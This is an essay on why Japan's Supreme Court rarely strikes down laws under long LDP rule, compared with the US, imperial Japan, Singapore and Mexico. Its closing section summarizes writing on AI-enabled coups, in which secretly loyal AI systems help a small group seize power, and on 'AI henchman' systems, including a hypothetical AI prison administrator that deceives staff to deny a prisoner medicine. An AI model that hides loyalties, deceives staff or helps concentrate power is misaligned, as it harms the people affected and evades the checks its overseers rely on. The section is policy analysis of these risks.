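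| Lower-house election | Largest gap in the weight of a vote | Supreme Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 4.99 to 1 | Unconstitutional, result stands (1976) |
| 1980 | 3.94 | State of unconstitutionality (1983) |
| 1983 | 4.40 | Unconstitutional, result stands (1985) |
| 1986 | 2.92 | Constitutional (1988) |
| 1990 | 3.18 | State of unconstitutionality (1993) |
| 2009 | 2.30 | State of unconstitutionality (2011) |
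| 2012 | 2.43 | State of unconstitutionality (2013) |
| 2014 | 2.13 | State of unconstitutionality (2015) |
| 2017 | 1.98 | Constitutional (2018) |
| 2021 | 2.08 | Constitutional (2023) |

The first rulings did the LDP little harm. After the 1985 judgment, parliament added eight seats in crowded districts and removed seven elsewhere. The party then won 300 of 512 seats in July 1986, one of its best results. This fits Ramseyer and Rasmusen's view that its leaders could by then accept fairer districts.

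The LDP has now produced lower house districts that meet the Court's standard. As of 2011, according to Law, it had never produced districts that did. In March 2011 the Court objected to a rule that gave every prefecture one seat before dividing the rest by population, and it repeated the objection in 2013 and 2015. The Hiroshima High Court and its Okayama branch went further in March 2013 and declared results from the 2012 election void. No court had done that since the war, and the Supreme Court overturned both rulings that November.

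In 2016 an LDP-led parliament adopted a formula tying seats more closely to population, and in 2022 it used the formula to move ten seats from less populous prefectures to Tokyo and other urban areas. One came from Yamaguchi, Shinzo Abe's prefecture. In the February 2026 election the gap in vote weight was 2.1 to 1, and Jiji Press' *11th Ruling Finds Japan Lower House Poll Constitutional* (2026) reported in June that all eleven high-court rulings so far had upheld the election. The Supreme Court had obtained much of what it asked for without voiding an election, and the LDP had given up some safe rural seats.

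The upper house has been slower to change. 日本時事新聞's *参院選の1票の格差3.13倍は「違憲状態」 最高裁大法廷、選挙無効の請求は退ける* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the gap reached 6.59 in 1992, and that the Court found a state of unconstitutionality in that year's election and in those of 2010 and 2013. In 2015 parliament merged four thinly populated prefectures into two districts, which cut the gap to about three. The Court accepted the next three elections.

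The mergers took safe seats from the LDP. To compensate its politicians, the LDP passed a law in 2018 letting parties reserve places at the top of their national lists, and it used these places for candidates from the merged prefectures. The Supreme Court upheld the reserved places in October 2026.

On November 11, 2026, however, the Court held that the July 2025 upper-house election, with a gap of 3.13, was held in an unconstitutional state. The Court had never before objected to an upper-house gap below four, according to *(Update) Japan Top Court Rules 2025 Election in Unconstitutional State* (2026). The gap had barely grown since 2022, but the majority found that parliament's efforts to reduce it had stalled. It did not fault parliament for waiting too long, because the Court's last three rulings had raised no such objection. Parliament will not have that excuse if it leaves the districts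 unchanged for the next election, in 2028.

Ten justices supported this finding and five, including Chief Justice Yukihiko Imasaki, did not. LDP cabinets had appointed all fifteen. The ruling also makes it harder for the party to undo the mergers and give each prefecture its own seat again, as it wants to do. Justice Mamoru Miura calculated that this would widen the gap to about 4.29 even if parliament added four seats. So far, nobody has lost a seat because of the ruling.

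### Rights rulings since 2013

In its 2013 inheritance ruling, the Court unanimously struck down a rule that gave a child born outside marriage half the share of a child born within it. The Court had upheld the rule by ten votes to five in 1995. It now cited changes in family life and public attitudes, and noted that children cannot choose their parents' marital status. Some LDP conservatives complained that the ruling would weaken marriage, but parliament amended the law within three months. The party's right wing had lost on an issue it cared about, but no policy of the government as a whole depended on the rule.

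On the same day in December 2015, the Court shortened the period in which divorced women could not remarry and upheld, by ten votes to five, the rule that married couples must share a surname. It upheld the surname rule again in 2021. LDP conservatives had resisted separate surnames for decades, but few of them cared how long divorced women had to wait to remarry. The two decisions are therefore some evidence that the Court gives way when the party cares strongly about an issue. However, the justices also had an ordinary legal reason to treat the cases differently, since modern paternity tests had removed much of the purpose of the longer waiting period.

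In October 2023 all fifteen justices held that the state could not require sterilization before changing a person's legal gender. A four-justice panel had upheld the same condition in 2019. Some LDP conservatives opposed dropping the condition, but it affected few people and the party had little at stake in it.

The eugenics ruling cost the government more money but did not threaten any current policy. The law dated from 1948, seven years before the LDP was founded, and parliament had repealed its eugenic provisions in 1996. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the government accepted that about 16,500 people had undergone forced sterilization. Its main defense was a 20-year limit on claims. The Court held that relying on this limit would be an abuse of rights, according to its summary of one of the judgments (Supreme Court of Japan, *2022 (Ju) 1411*, 2024). Prime Minister Fumio Kishida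 apologized to the victims, and parliament later agreed to pay each of them 15 million yen.

In June 2025 the Court canceled welfare cuts that the LDP had promised voters. The party had called for a 10 percent cut in benefits during the 2012 election campaign, and after winning it reduced the basic living allowance in stages between 2013 and 2015. The Court ruled against the cuts because the health minister had used a faulty adjustment for falling prices. It relied on the welfare statute, not the constitution, so the case is not on the list of fourteen. It also refused the recipients damages. By then the government had saved money from the cuts for more than a decade, and it later decided to return only part of that money to most recipients.

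A week after its upper-house ruling in November 2026, the Court considered the ban on voting by prisoners. The plaintiff had served a seven-year sentence for fraud and wanted damages for the elections he had missed. Under the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, parliament may restrict the right to vote only for compelling reasons. The majority still declined to hold the ban unconstitutional for now, but said some review was becoming necessary. Six justices disagreed, according to 日本時事新聞's *受刑者の選挙権制限、最高裁が「直ちに」違憲といえずと判断 15人中6人は違憲と意見* (2026). The LDP had little to lose either way, so the majority's caution was probably not a favor to the party.

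### Other explanations of restraint

Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the justices support the LDP's positions mainly because LDP cabinets have recently appointed them. Matsui puts more weight on legal habit, and thinks Japanese judges are reluctant to treat the constitution as law they must enforce like an ordinary statute. This explains the welfare ruling better than party control does, because the justices were willing to cancel a flagship LDP policy when a statute gave them grounds. Upham has likewise found that Japanese courts freely reshaped employment and divorce law, where parliament could overrule them.

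In *Constitutional Adjudication in Japan*, Haley argues that judges share their society's outlook and assume that a law reflects a consensus, not just the will of a majority. Such a court would tend to wait until public opinion had changed. Haley's explanation fits the inheritance rule, which the court upheld in 1995 and struck down in 2013. Party control doesn't explain that change, because the LDP was in government both times. Haley's explanation works less well for the strike rulings of the late 1960s, when the justices sided with public employees during a fierce political fight.

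Some justices seem to have feared that the government would ignore them. Law interviewed seven current or former members of the Court. Asked what means the Court had to make politicians comply, one replied, "We don't have any." Another compared the power to strike down laws to a ceremonial sword best left on the mantelpiece, because drawing it would show that the blade is dull. They had some reason to worry. Parliament took until 1995 to act on the Court's 1973 ruling on killing a parent. In 2008 the government said it would disregard a Nagoya High Court opinion that Japan's air transport missions in Iraq violated Article 9.

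This fear explains the district cases better than party control does. A court that simply wanted to help the LDP could have approved the districts, as it approved the canvassing ban. Instead, it repeatedly embarrassed the party but avoided any order the party might refuse to obey. At least one justice disagreed with this account, telling Law that the Court's conservatism had more to do with who its members were.

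The Cold War probably influenced judges too, particularly in cases about strikes and political leaflets. Law heard of a senior research judge at the Court who could not sympathize with people claiming freedom of expression because, in the judge's view, they were all Communists. Law thought the Cold War could not be the whole explanation, because the Court still struck down few laws two decades after the Cold War ended. The Court has struck down laws more often since Law wrote, which makes the explanation somewhat more plausible if judges with Cold War attitudes took a generation to retire.

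Workload accounts for some of the low count. The Court receives roughly 10,000 cases a year. According to Matsui, it disposes of most appeals without discussion, on the recommendation of one justice advised by a research judge. There are about thirty research judges, all experienced career judges. This system favors settled precedent. It explains the routine rejection of thousands of non-political appeals better than any theory about the LDP does, but it does not explain how the justices decide the few cases that all fifteen hear.

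A justice who serves six years has little time to develop new doctrine or persuade seven colleagues to adopt it, and striking down a law takes eight votes. But rapid turnover also makes it easy to abandon a precedent, as the Court did in its rulings on strikes in 1973 and sterilization in 2023. Short tenures therefore explain the Court's sudden changes better than its restraint. They also partly reflect party control, since LDP cabinets chose to appoint people in their sixties.

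Party control remains a strong explanation for why the Court has never decided whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional under Article 9. One justice told Law that the Court felt caught between the public, most of whom then opposed amending the article, and the government and its American ally. The Court's silence left LDP governments free to build up the armed forces as they liked, though it may have looked neutral.

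### The same-sex marriage cases

The next major test is same-sex marriage, which Japanese law does not allow. Couples have brought six lawsuits, and high courts found the law unconstitutional in five of them. In the sixth, in November 2025, the Tokyo High Court upheld the law, reasoning that parliament had broad discretion to define marriage and should debate the question, according to JURIST's *Tokyo High Court ruling upholds same-sex marriage ban* (2025). The judges on the other five panels ruled against a law that the governing party defends, even though the Secretariat still decides where they work. But many presiding judges on high courts are close to retirement and have few future postings at stake.

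A five-member bench sent all six same-sex marriage appeals to the full Court in March 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court to Issue Unified Ruling on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026) said a decision could come in 2027 at the earliest because the justices had other cases to finish. News On Japan's *Same-Sex Couples Await Landmark Supreme Court Ruling* gave the same estimate on December 1. Three days later, CNA's *Japan court recognises overseas same-sex marriage* (2026) reported that a Japanese court had recognized a same-sex marriage that took place in France.

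The explanations of the court's restraint imply different rulings on same-sex marriage. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and many other LDP conservatives oppose it, so a court that followed the party would uphold the ban. Surveys show that most Japanese people favor allowing it (Editorji, *Japan court terms ban on same sex marriage a rights violation*), so justices who follow public opinion would be more likely to strike the ban down. Justices who mainly fear that parliament will ignore them might find something like a state of unconstitutionality and ask parliament to act.

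If the court upheld the marriage law, we would not learn much about the LDP's influence, because justices who sincerely believe that parliament should define marriage would vote the same way as justices who wanted to please the party. A ruling against the law would be stronger evidence against party control than any ruling since 2013, especially while the LDP holds two-thirds of the lower house.

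## Comparison across countries: the United States, imperial Japan, Singapore and Mexico

Japan's courts changed little after the LDP lost power, so Japan's history is not enough to tell whether the party's long rule had shaped them, and comparison with other countries is a further test. Ramseyer argued that politicians protect judges when they expect elections to continue but do not expect to win them all. American politicians are in that position. Japan's prewar rulers could not be sure that elections would continue, and Singapore's governing party has good reason to expect to win every time. In Mexico, one ruling party strengthened the courts as its own power declined, and thirty years later a much stronger party replaced the judges.

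| | Did rulers expect elections to continue? | Did they expect to win? | Main tools over judges | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Not for long | Appointments; statutes on the size and powers of courts | Chose like-minded judges, then mostly left them alone |
| Imperial Japan, 1890–1932 | Doubtful | Two parties alternated from 1924 | Justice Ministry control of appointments and promotions; statutes | Disputed |
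| Singapore since 1965 | Yes | Yes | Transfers of lower-court judges; easy constitutional amendment | Kept commercial courts reliable and limited political challenges by law |
| Mexico, 1994 | Yes | Less and less | Constitutional amendment, with opposition votes | Replaced the Supreme Court and gave it new powers |
| Mexico, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Constitutional amendment | Replaced judges through popular elections |

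### The United States

In the United States, the president chooses federal judges with the Senate's consent, and politicians can do little to a judge's career afterward. A few judges hope for promotion to a higher court. Researchers disagree about whether that hope affects rulings, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen think any effect is modest.

The constitution partly explains this, since it bars Congress from cutting judges' pay and allows removal only by impeachment. But a party that holds the presidency and both houses of Congress can still use ordinary statutes to add judgeships, take whole classes of cases away from the courts, or leave judges' pay unchanged while prices rise. American parties have seldom used these powers to punish judges. Rasmusen and Ramseyer attribute this to mutual restraint between parties that take turns in office.

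The parties lacked this restraint at first. In early 1801 the defeated Federalists created sixteen new judgeships, which President John Adams filled in his last weeks in office. Thomas Jefferson's party abolished the posts the following year. This was the first transfer of power between American parties, so neither side yet had reason to trust the other.

Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937 is harder for the theory to explain. Roosevelt had just carried 46 of the 48 states, and the Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate. He asked Congress for up to six more justices because the Court had struck down much of his economic program. A party with such a majority had little to fear from the next election, yet Democratic senators helped defeat the plan. Some distrusted a president with that much power over the Court, and the justices had begun to uphold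 his laws. An LDP prime minister with a similar majority could have counted on much better party discipline.

American parties also rarely control the whole government at once. The Democrats held the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995, almost exactly the years of the LDP's unbroken rule. But they held the presidency for only 14 of those 40 years, so they never controlled the appointment of judges for long.

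Because the parties alternate in power, presidents also prefer young justices, who can serve through several later presidencies. The four justices who joined the Court between 2017 and 2022 were 48 to 53 years old when they joined. Presidents can also pick lower-court judges who share their views. Ramseyer and Rasmusen write that such judges enforce the president's policies because they want those policies themselves.

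Researchers can therefore often predict how American judges will decide sensitive cases from the party that appointed them. Ramseyer takes this as a sign of independence, because judges who feared the politicians now in office would change their rulings whenever the government changed. The argument shows that judges are free from the current government, but many Americans who complain about political judges are worried that presidents choose them for their politics.

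Politicians' restraint toward judges is a habit they can break. In March 2025 President Donald Trump called for the impeachment of a federal judge who had blocked deportations, and Chief Justice John Roberts publicly objected. Removing a judge takes two-thirds of the Senate, a majority that neither party has held since the 1960s.

### Imperial Japan

A small group of leaders, known as the oligarchs, governed Japan after overthrowing the shogun's government in 1868. They issued a constitution in 1889 and held the first parliamentary election in 1890. Political parties gradually gained influence, and from 1924 the leaders of two parties took turns as prime minister. That ended in May 1932, when naval officers murdered Prime Minister Tsuyoshi Inukai.

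Ramseyer and Rosenbluth (1995) note in *The Courts* that most scholars call imperial Japan's judges independent in some ways and not in others. According to Pekkanen (1995) in *Politics of Oligarchy Summary*, Ramseyer and Rosenbluth themselves believe that neither the oligarchs nor the party politicians kept the courts independent.

They compare the oligarchs to companies in a price-fixing cartel. The oligarchs were safest if they all kept politics among themselves, but each could gain by seeking support outside the group. Taisuke Itagaki, whom the others had pushed aside, founded a party in 1874 and petitioned for an elected parliament. The next year he founded a successor party, but soon dissolved it when his colleagues let him back into the government. Aritomo Yamagata, who was not good at popular politics, built a personal following in the army instead. His independent army later helped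 bring down elected government. Leaders who could not trust one another to keep a bargain were unlikely to create strong courts and then leave them alone.

The law in imperial Japan gave judges a good deal of protection. A minister could force a judge to retire only if the judge was no longer able to work and a higher court agreed. Pekkanen reports that Ramseyer and Rosenbluth argue the oligarchs got around this by paying judges to retire and by filling the higher courts with supporters who would approve removals. Party politicians at first cared less about judges than about governors and police chiefs, who could help them win elections. From the mid-1920s, parties routinely replaced senior police officials when they took office. After becoming prime minister in December 1931, Inukai made sweeping changes among judges and prosecutors as well.

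#### The attack on the Russian prince

The most famous case of the period supports both sides. In May 1891 a policeman named Sanzo Tsuda wounded the Russian crown prince, the future Nicholas II, with a sword in Otsu. The cabinet feared Russian revenge and wanted Tsuda executed under a law on attacks against Japan's own imperial family. Korekata Kojima, the head of the highest court, believed the ordinary law on attempted murder applied, and the maximum sentence under that law was life imprisonment.

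The Japan Times (2019) reports that Prime Minister Masayoshi Matsukata then told the justice minister to try to influence the judges who would hear the case. Several wavered. The newspaper suggests that regional rivalry may have strengthened their resistance, because men from a few domains held the best government posts while many judges, including Kojima, came from elsewhere. The judges sentenced Tsuda to life imprisonment.

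Kojima became a hero of judicial independence, although he was not on the panel and had lobbied its members. He defended the court system against the cabinet by pressuring individual judges, much as Kenta Hiraga later pressured Shigeo Fukushima in the Naganuma case. Kojima resigned in 1892 after being accused of gambling at cards, even though a disciplinary court had dismissed the charge.

#### Were prewar judges secure?

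Haley rejects Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's account, which he calls eloquent but detached from its historical context. The 1889 constitution had judges act "in the name of the emperor", which gave them a stronger claim to freedom from interference than the military had. An 1890 law gave them life tenure and barred the government from moving them or cutting their pay against their will. Haley finds no sign that people at the time worried about politicians interfering with judges. Lawyers complained instead about prosecutors, who influenced judges' assignments. In 1935 a prosecutor became head of the highest court over the objections of career judges, who wanted one of their own.

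A dispute over pay shows how far the law protected judges. In 1931, during the Depression, the government cut officials' salaries but could not legally cut those of judges. Prosecutors objected that this was unfair. In May, according to United Press Association's *Judges in Japan*, the judges met to draw up a protest and discussed what to do if the government rejected it. They dismissed working slowly as undignified and talked of working faster instead, since a bribery case involving a cabinet minister was waiting to be heard. The government considered changing the law. By December the last judge holding out had agreed to a "voluntary" cut, and the government dropped the idea.

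This evidence supports Haley's view more than it may seem to. The government had to ask for a modest saving and needed months to obtain it. But the judges gave way because parliament could change the statute that protected them, as it had done before. In 1913 parliament closed 128 of 312 courts and allowed judges to be transferred without their consent, and the government dismissed 232 of 1,510 judges and prosecutors. Part of the purpose was to save money, so the dismissals were not simply a political purge. Still, tenure that a parliament can suspend for a reorganization is much weaker than life tenure under the American constitution.

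Imperial Japan poses a further difficulty for Ramseyer's theory. Two parties alternated in office from 1924 to 1932, which should have encouraged restraint unless politicians doubted that elections would last. They had reason to doubt it, because the army answered to the emperor instead of the cabinet. But parliament gave all men over 25 the vote in 1925, which suggests that many politicians expected elections to matter for a long time. Hindsight makes it easy to overestimate their fears. They may have had too little time to learn restraint, since the American parties had behaved just as badly in 1801.

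### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. A split in the party nearly brought down its government in the early 1960s. Since independence in 1965, opposition parties have sometimes won seats, but the PAP has never come close to losing power. In the 2025 election it won 87 of 97 elected seats. Amending the constitution normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the elected members, so the party can usually amend it alone.

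Judges of the higher courts have secure jobs until 65, and the government can remove one only if a tribunal of fellow judges recommends it. But the government can also appoint judicial commissioners, who have a judge's powers, for a short period or even a single case.

Singapore's lower-court judges had much less protection in the 1980s. A Legal Service Commission, headed by the Chief Justice, appointed them and could move them between the courts and government legal offices, so a judge could become a prosecutor. Defenders of the arrangement said the country was so small that it could hardly staff two separate services. In 2022 Singapore created a separate service for judges, also under the Chief Justice.

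#### The Jeyaretnam case

In 1981 J. B. Jeyaretnam, the leader of the Workers' Party, became the first opposition politician to win a seat in parliament since Singapore's independence. Prosecutors later charged him and a colleague with diverting checks to keep money from the party's creditors, and with making a false declaration. Michael Khoo, a senior district judge, acquitted them on every charge except one, over a check for 400 Singapore dollars. He fined Jeyaretnam 1,000 dollars, and Jeyaretnam would have lost his seat if the fine had been 2,000.

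The prosecution appealed, and Chief Justice Wee Chong Jin ordered new trials on some of the charges. Seven months after the original verdict, before the new trials began, Khoo was working as a prosecutor in the Attorney-General's office. Another judge convicted both men. A later appeal reduced their sentences but left each with a fine of 5,000 dollars, and Jeyaretnam lost his seat.

A government inquiry in 1986 found no evidence that ministers had interfered. It established that the Chief Justice had decided on Khoo's transfer after consulting the Attorney-General, but it did not investigate why. In parliament, some speakers called the transfer routine and its timing a coincidence, while others linked it to how Khoo had handled the case. The reasons for Fukushima's postings are similarly uncertain. Even so, other judges could see what had happened to Khoo and decide for themselves why.

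#### The end of appeals to London

Singapore had kept a British court, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, as its final court of appeal. Singapore's courts struck Jeyaretnam off the roll of lawyers because of his conviction, and he appealed that decision to the Privy Council. In 1988 the Privy Council restored him to the roll and said that he had suffered "a grievous injustice". It had no power to cancel the conviction, and Singapore's president refused to pardon him.

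In 1989 Singapore's parliament ended appeals to the Privy Council in London in lawyers' disciplinary cases and allowed civil appeals only if both sides had agreed in advance. It abolished the remaining appeals in 1994. Many former British colonies did the same because they wanted their own highest court, so the 1994 abolition was unremarkable, but the timing of the 1989 restrictions is more suspicious.

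The government also responded quickly when Singapore's own judges ruled against it. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal ordered the release of four people whom the government had detained without trial under the Internal Security Act. The court said that judges could examine whether the government had proper grounds for such detentions. In January 1989 parliament, where the PAP held 80 of 81 elected seats, changed the constitution and the Act to prevent most such review. The judges kept their jobs, and the PAP had little need to punish them when it could change the constitution in a few weeks.

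#### Good courts for business

Defenders of Singapore's courts point to their excellent reputation in commercial cases. Companies with no connection to the country choose to settle disputes there. In 2015 Singapore opened an international commercial court that includes foreign judges.

This reputation is compatible with political control. The PAP has built its support on economic growth, which depends on foreign investors who want their contracts enforced. The party rarely cares which company wins a case, but it has much more at stake when an opposition leader is on trial or a detainee challenges the government. A dominant party may therefore want courts that are reliable in business cases and compliant in political ones, and it can have both if judges know which cases are political. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's findings in Japan are consistent with this, since judges who ruled for taxpayers did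 not suffer for it.

Critics of Singapore's courts cite the many defamation suits that PAP leaders have won against opponents. The usual reply is that the defendants could not prove their statements true. Singapore's libel law favors the person suing, and its detention law has favored the government since 1989, so an honest judge who applies either will often rule for the government's side. This is the best argument that the judges are individually independent, although it leaves the opposition no better off. The PAP's record therefore shows more clearly that a dominant party will limit what courts can do than that it controls how judges think.

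### Mexico

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. For most of that time its presidents could count on a friendly Supreme Court, and justices often left when a new president took office.

In 1994 the PRI was in trouble. An armed uprising began in the southern state of Chiapas in January, and a gunman killed the party's presidential candidate in March. His replacement, Ernesto Zedillo, won in August with about half the vote, a poor result by the party's standards. Within days of taking office in December, Zedillo proposed a reform of the courts.

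The reform retired every Supreme Court justice and cut the Court from 26 seats to 11. New justices needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate and served 15-year terms. A new council took over the careers of lower-court judges. One-third of either house could now ask the Court to strike down a law, which it could do with eight votes.

*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) summarizes political scientist Jodi Finkel's argument that the PRI was insuring itself against defeat. A party that expected to be in opposition soon would want the right to challenge new laws. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

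But the reform did little to weaken the PRI at first. The party still held nearly three-quarters of the Senate, so it could approve all eleven new justices on its own. No opposition party had the third of either house needed to challenge a law, so they had to combine. Zedillo also wanted to reassure voters and investors that the law would be enforced. Insurance explains the powers he gave the Court better than those aims do, since a president interested only in crime or investment had little reason to help a legislative minority.

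#### The 2024 amendment

The reformed Court became a serious obstacle to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who won the presidency in 2018 as the leader of Morena, a left-wing party he had founded. In 2023 the Court struck down his changes to the election authorities and blocked the transfer of the National Guard to the army. He accused the judges of serving the rich and proposed that voters elect them.

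Morena's candidate, Claudia Sheinbaum, won the presidency in June 2024 with about 60 percent of the vote. The party and its allies took nearly three-quarters of the seats in the lower house with little more than half the vote. They were just short of two-thirds in the Senate, but an opposition senator gave them the vote they needed. The amendment became law in September, two weeks before López Obrador left office.

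Mexico's 2024 constitutional amendment ended the terms of roughly 1,600 federal judges and provided for elections to fill their posts, half in 2025 and the rest in 2027. It reduced the Supreme Court to nine members and created an elected tribunal that can dismiss judges, with no appeal. In November 2024 seven of the old Court's eleven justices were ready to strike down parts of the amendment, but a rule adopted in 1994 required eight votes.

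Morena's supporters had reason to complain about the courts, which many Mexicans thought corrupt and slow, and where relatives of judges often held jobs. Many American states also elect judges, so elections alone do not prove an attempt at control. But Mexico also removed every sitting judge instead of only changing how it would choose future ones, and Morena controlled two of the three committees that screened candidates, those named by the president and by Congress.

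#### The votes of 2025 and the new courts

On June 1, 2025, Mexicans voted for 881 federal judges, including the entire Supreme Court. Only about 13 percent of voters took part. The ballots listed dozens of unfamiliar names, and in many places people received printed sheets suggesting whom to choose. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on such sheets. Three of them were sitting justices whom López Obrador had appointed. The new Chief Justice, Hugo Aguilar, was an Indigenous lawyer who had worked in López Obrador's government.

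Because so few people voted, a party that could organize even a small share of its supporters had a large advantage. Elections can therefore give a dominant party much the same influence over the courts as appointments would, while making it look as if the public had chosen the judges.

The new Court took office in September 2025. In November it rejected appeals by companies belonging to Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire and loud critic of the government, leaving them with tax bills of around 50 billion pesos. The government had wanted this result, but lower courts had already ruled against the companies, which had delayed payment for years, so an independent court might well have rejected the appeals too.

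Congress meanwhile reduced judges' powers. In October 2024 it barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. A year later it restricted the *amparo*, the lawsuit Mexicans use to protect themselves against official acts, and made it harder for judges to suspend a government decision while a case is pending. These limits apply whoever wins the judicial elections, so they are better evidence of Morena's aims than one tax case.

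Morena acted much faster than the LDP ever did, probably because it had inherited a hostile court. The LDP's first cabinets found conservative senior judges already in place and could wait for retirements. Morena faced justices with years left to serve. Most had been chosen by presidents from other parties or had turned against López Obrador after he appointed them.

### When close competition makes things worse

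Popova objects that governments in insecure democracies pressure judges most when they might lose. She tested this in *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, using disputes over who could run for parliament in Ukraine in 2002 and Russia in 2003. Ukraine's election was closer, so political insurance theory predicts that its courts would be more independent than Russia's.

The two countries had similar election laws, which let courts remove candidates for breaking campaign rules or giving false information. In St. Petersburg, a court removed the front-runner in one district for claiming two university degrees when he had one. The rival who had sued him still lost, because more people voted "against all" than for any candidate.

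Popova collected data on about 3,000 candidates in each country, of whom 134 in Ukraine and 118 in Russia went to court. She estimated how likely each kind of candidate was to win in court. Observers had found that government supporters broke the rules more than others, often by using public money and staff, so impartial judges should have ruled against them more often.

In Ukraine, government supporters had a large advantage in court. Among candidates with a realistic chance of election, a supporter had an 89 percent chance of winning a case, 27 percentage points higher than an opponent of the government. Among candidates with no real chance of election, the gap was almost 25 points. In Russia, the corresponding gaps were about 12 and 5 points, and neither was statistically significant.

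The data are stronger evidence of bias in Ukraine than of a difference between Ukraine and Russia. Among Russian candidates with a chance of election, the probability of winning in court is estimated at between 46 and 100 percent for government supporters and between 34 and 96 percent for opponents. Bias in Russia could therefore have been as large as in Ukraine without this study detecting it.

If Russian judges were freer in these cases, it may only be because President Vladimir Putin did not need them. *Judges and Politicians* explains that his government later changed the party registration rules, which crippled two liberal parties before the 2007 election. The PAP likewise changed the law instead of fighting over individual cases. In a later essay, Popova suggested that the political use of Russia's courts would increase if Putin's government weakened.

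*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* looks for the same pattern in 97 countries with contested elections between 2000 and 2008. It measures competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, and independence by an expert survey scored from 0 to 10. As competition goes from its lowest to its highest level, the predicted independence score rises from about 4 to 7 in countries with strong civil liberties and falls from about 6 to 2 in countries with weak ones.

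In 2004, after the opposition in Ecuador tried to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez, he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and appointed their own. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, the public rioted, and Congress removed Gutiérrez the next year.

The study compares averages between countries and does not follow any country as its elections become more competitive. Independent courts may also help keep elections competitive, so the cause could run the other way. Only 13 of the 97 countries scored below the middle of the study's competition scale, so the sample includes few dominant parties. For countries between the two extremes of civil liberty, the study finds no clear effect in either direction.

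### What four chosen cases can show

Ramseyer developed his theory with the United States and Japan in mind, so those cases were almost bound to fit it reasonably well. A fairer test would include dominant parties with strong courts. South Africa's African National Congress won every national election from 1994 to 2019 with a large majority. Yet in 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the sitting president, Jacob Zuma, had violated the constitution by failing to repay public money spent on his home, and Zuma apologized.

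South Africa is compatible with the theory. The white-minority government that negotiated the end of its own rule wanted a strong court because it knew it would lose the coming election. The African National Congress then inherited that court, much as Morena inherited the one the PRI had created, but the two parties treated their courts very differently. A dominant party's secure position may therefore remove one reason for restraint, but what the party does also depends on its leaders' beliefs, its internal divisions and the likely public reaction.

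The four countries also differ in ways unrelated to elections. The United States and Singapore have English-style legal systems, while Japan and Mexico follow continental European models, and experts tend to rate courts in the English tradition as more independent. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a party's electoral prospects from those of legal tradition, wealth and the age of the democracy.

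Mexico is the most informative of the four because its legal tradition stayed the same while its politics changed. As the theory predicts, its rulers strengthened the Court when they were losing support, and a new party replaced the judges when it had a commanding majority. However, the two events were thirty years apart and much else changed in between, and the PRI also replaced a whole Supreme Court.

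If Morena's support declines, Mexico will be a better test of the two theories. The insurance theory predicts that the party would then give judges more protection, as the PRI did. Popova's theory predicts that it would use judges to stay in office, and the elected disciplinary tribunal would make this easier.

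## How far the argument carries over to a secure controller of transformative AI

The LDP, Singapore's PAP and Mexico's Morena all depended on officials, police and judges to carry out their decisions, and on voters to keep re-electing them. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that a future ruler could do without much of this cooperation. They have in mind something like transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most human work. A secure controller is a person or group that commands such AI and has little reason to fear losing that command. It would be surer of its position than the LDP ever was, so Ramseyer's argument seems to imply that it would have even less use for independent judges.

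### What writers on AI and power claim

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. A coup today needs many people to go along with it, and AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. Leaders might make AI workers personally loyal to them, or someone might build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. A few people might also keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to themselves.

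*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the user into too much trouble. Human officials who break the law risk prison or a lawsuit, but an AI system does not. In one example, an American prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute covers only "persons", the system deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, and the state may be immune. The paper proposes that the law require AI agents in such posts to refuse illegal orders.

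Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no plotter in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. AI officials that the state really controlled would not build up their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

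None of these writers relies on the insurance theory, and no work published in 2026 appears to apply it to AI. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026) comes fairly close by proposing to build principles of judicial review into AI systems, but it is a proposal about how to design a check, while the insurance theory is about why a ruler would accept one. Any comparison between the LDP and a secure controller of AI is therefore an inference, and it has all the weaknesses of the Japanese evidence. One weakness is that the LDP did nothing to protect judges between 2007 and 2009, when it had good reason to expect defeat, so it isn't clear that insecurity would lead an AI controller to protect them.

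### The chance of losing power

The LDP had to win elections and keep its factions together, and in 1993 it failed at both. A secure controller is by definition unlikely to lose power. It might also fail Ramseyer's other condition, that politicians expect elections to continue. Hadshar suggests in an interview with Qureshi that elections might go on but stop mattering, without a coup. In that case the controller would resemble imperial Japan's oligarchs more than the LDP, since the oligarchs had more to fear from one another than from voters.

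An elected president with obedient AI officials would be somewhere in between. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that human officials who carry out a president's unlawful order may face prosecution under the next president. AI officials would not fear this, but the president would still have to leave office eventually and might want fair judges then.

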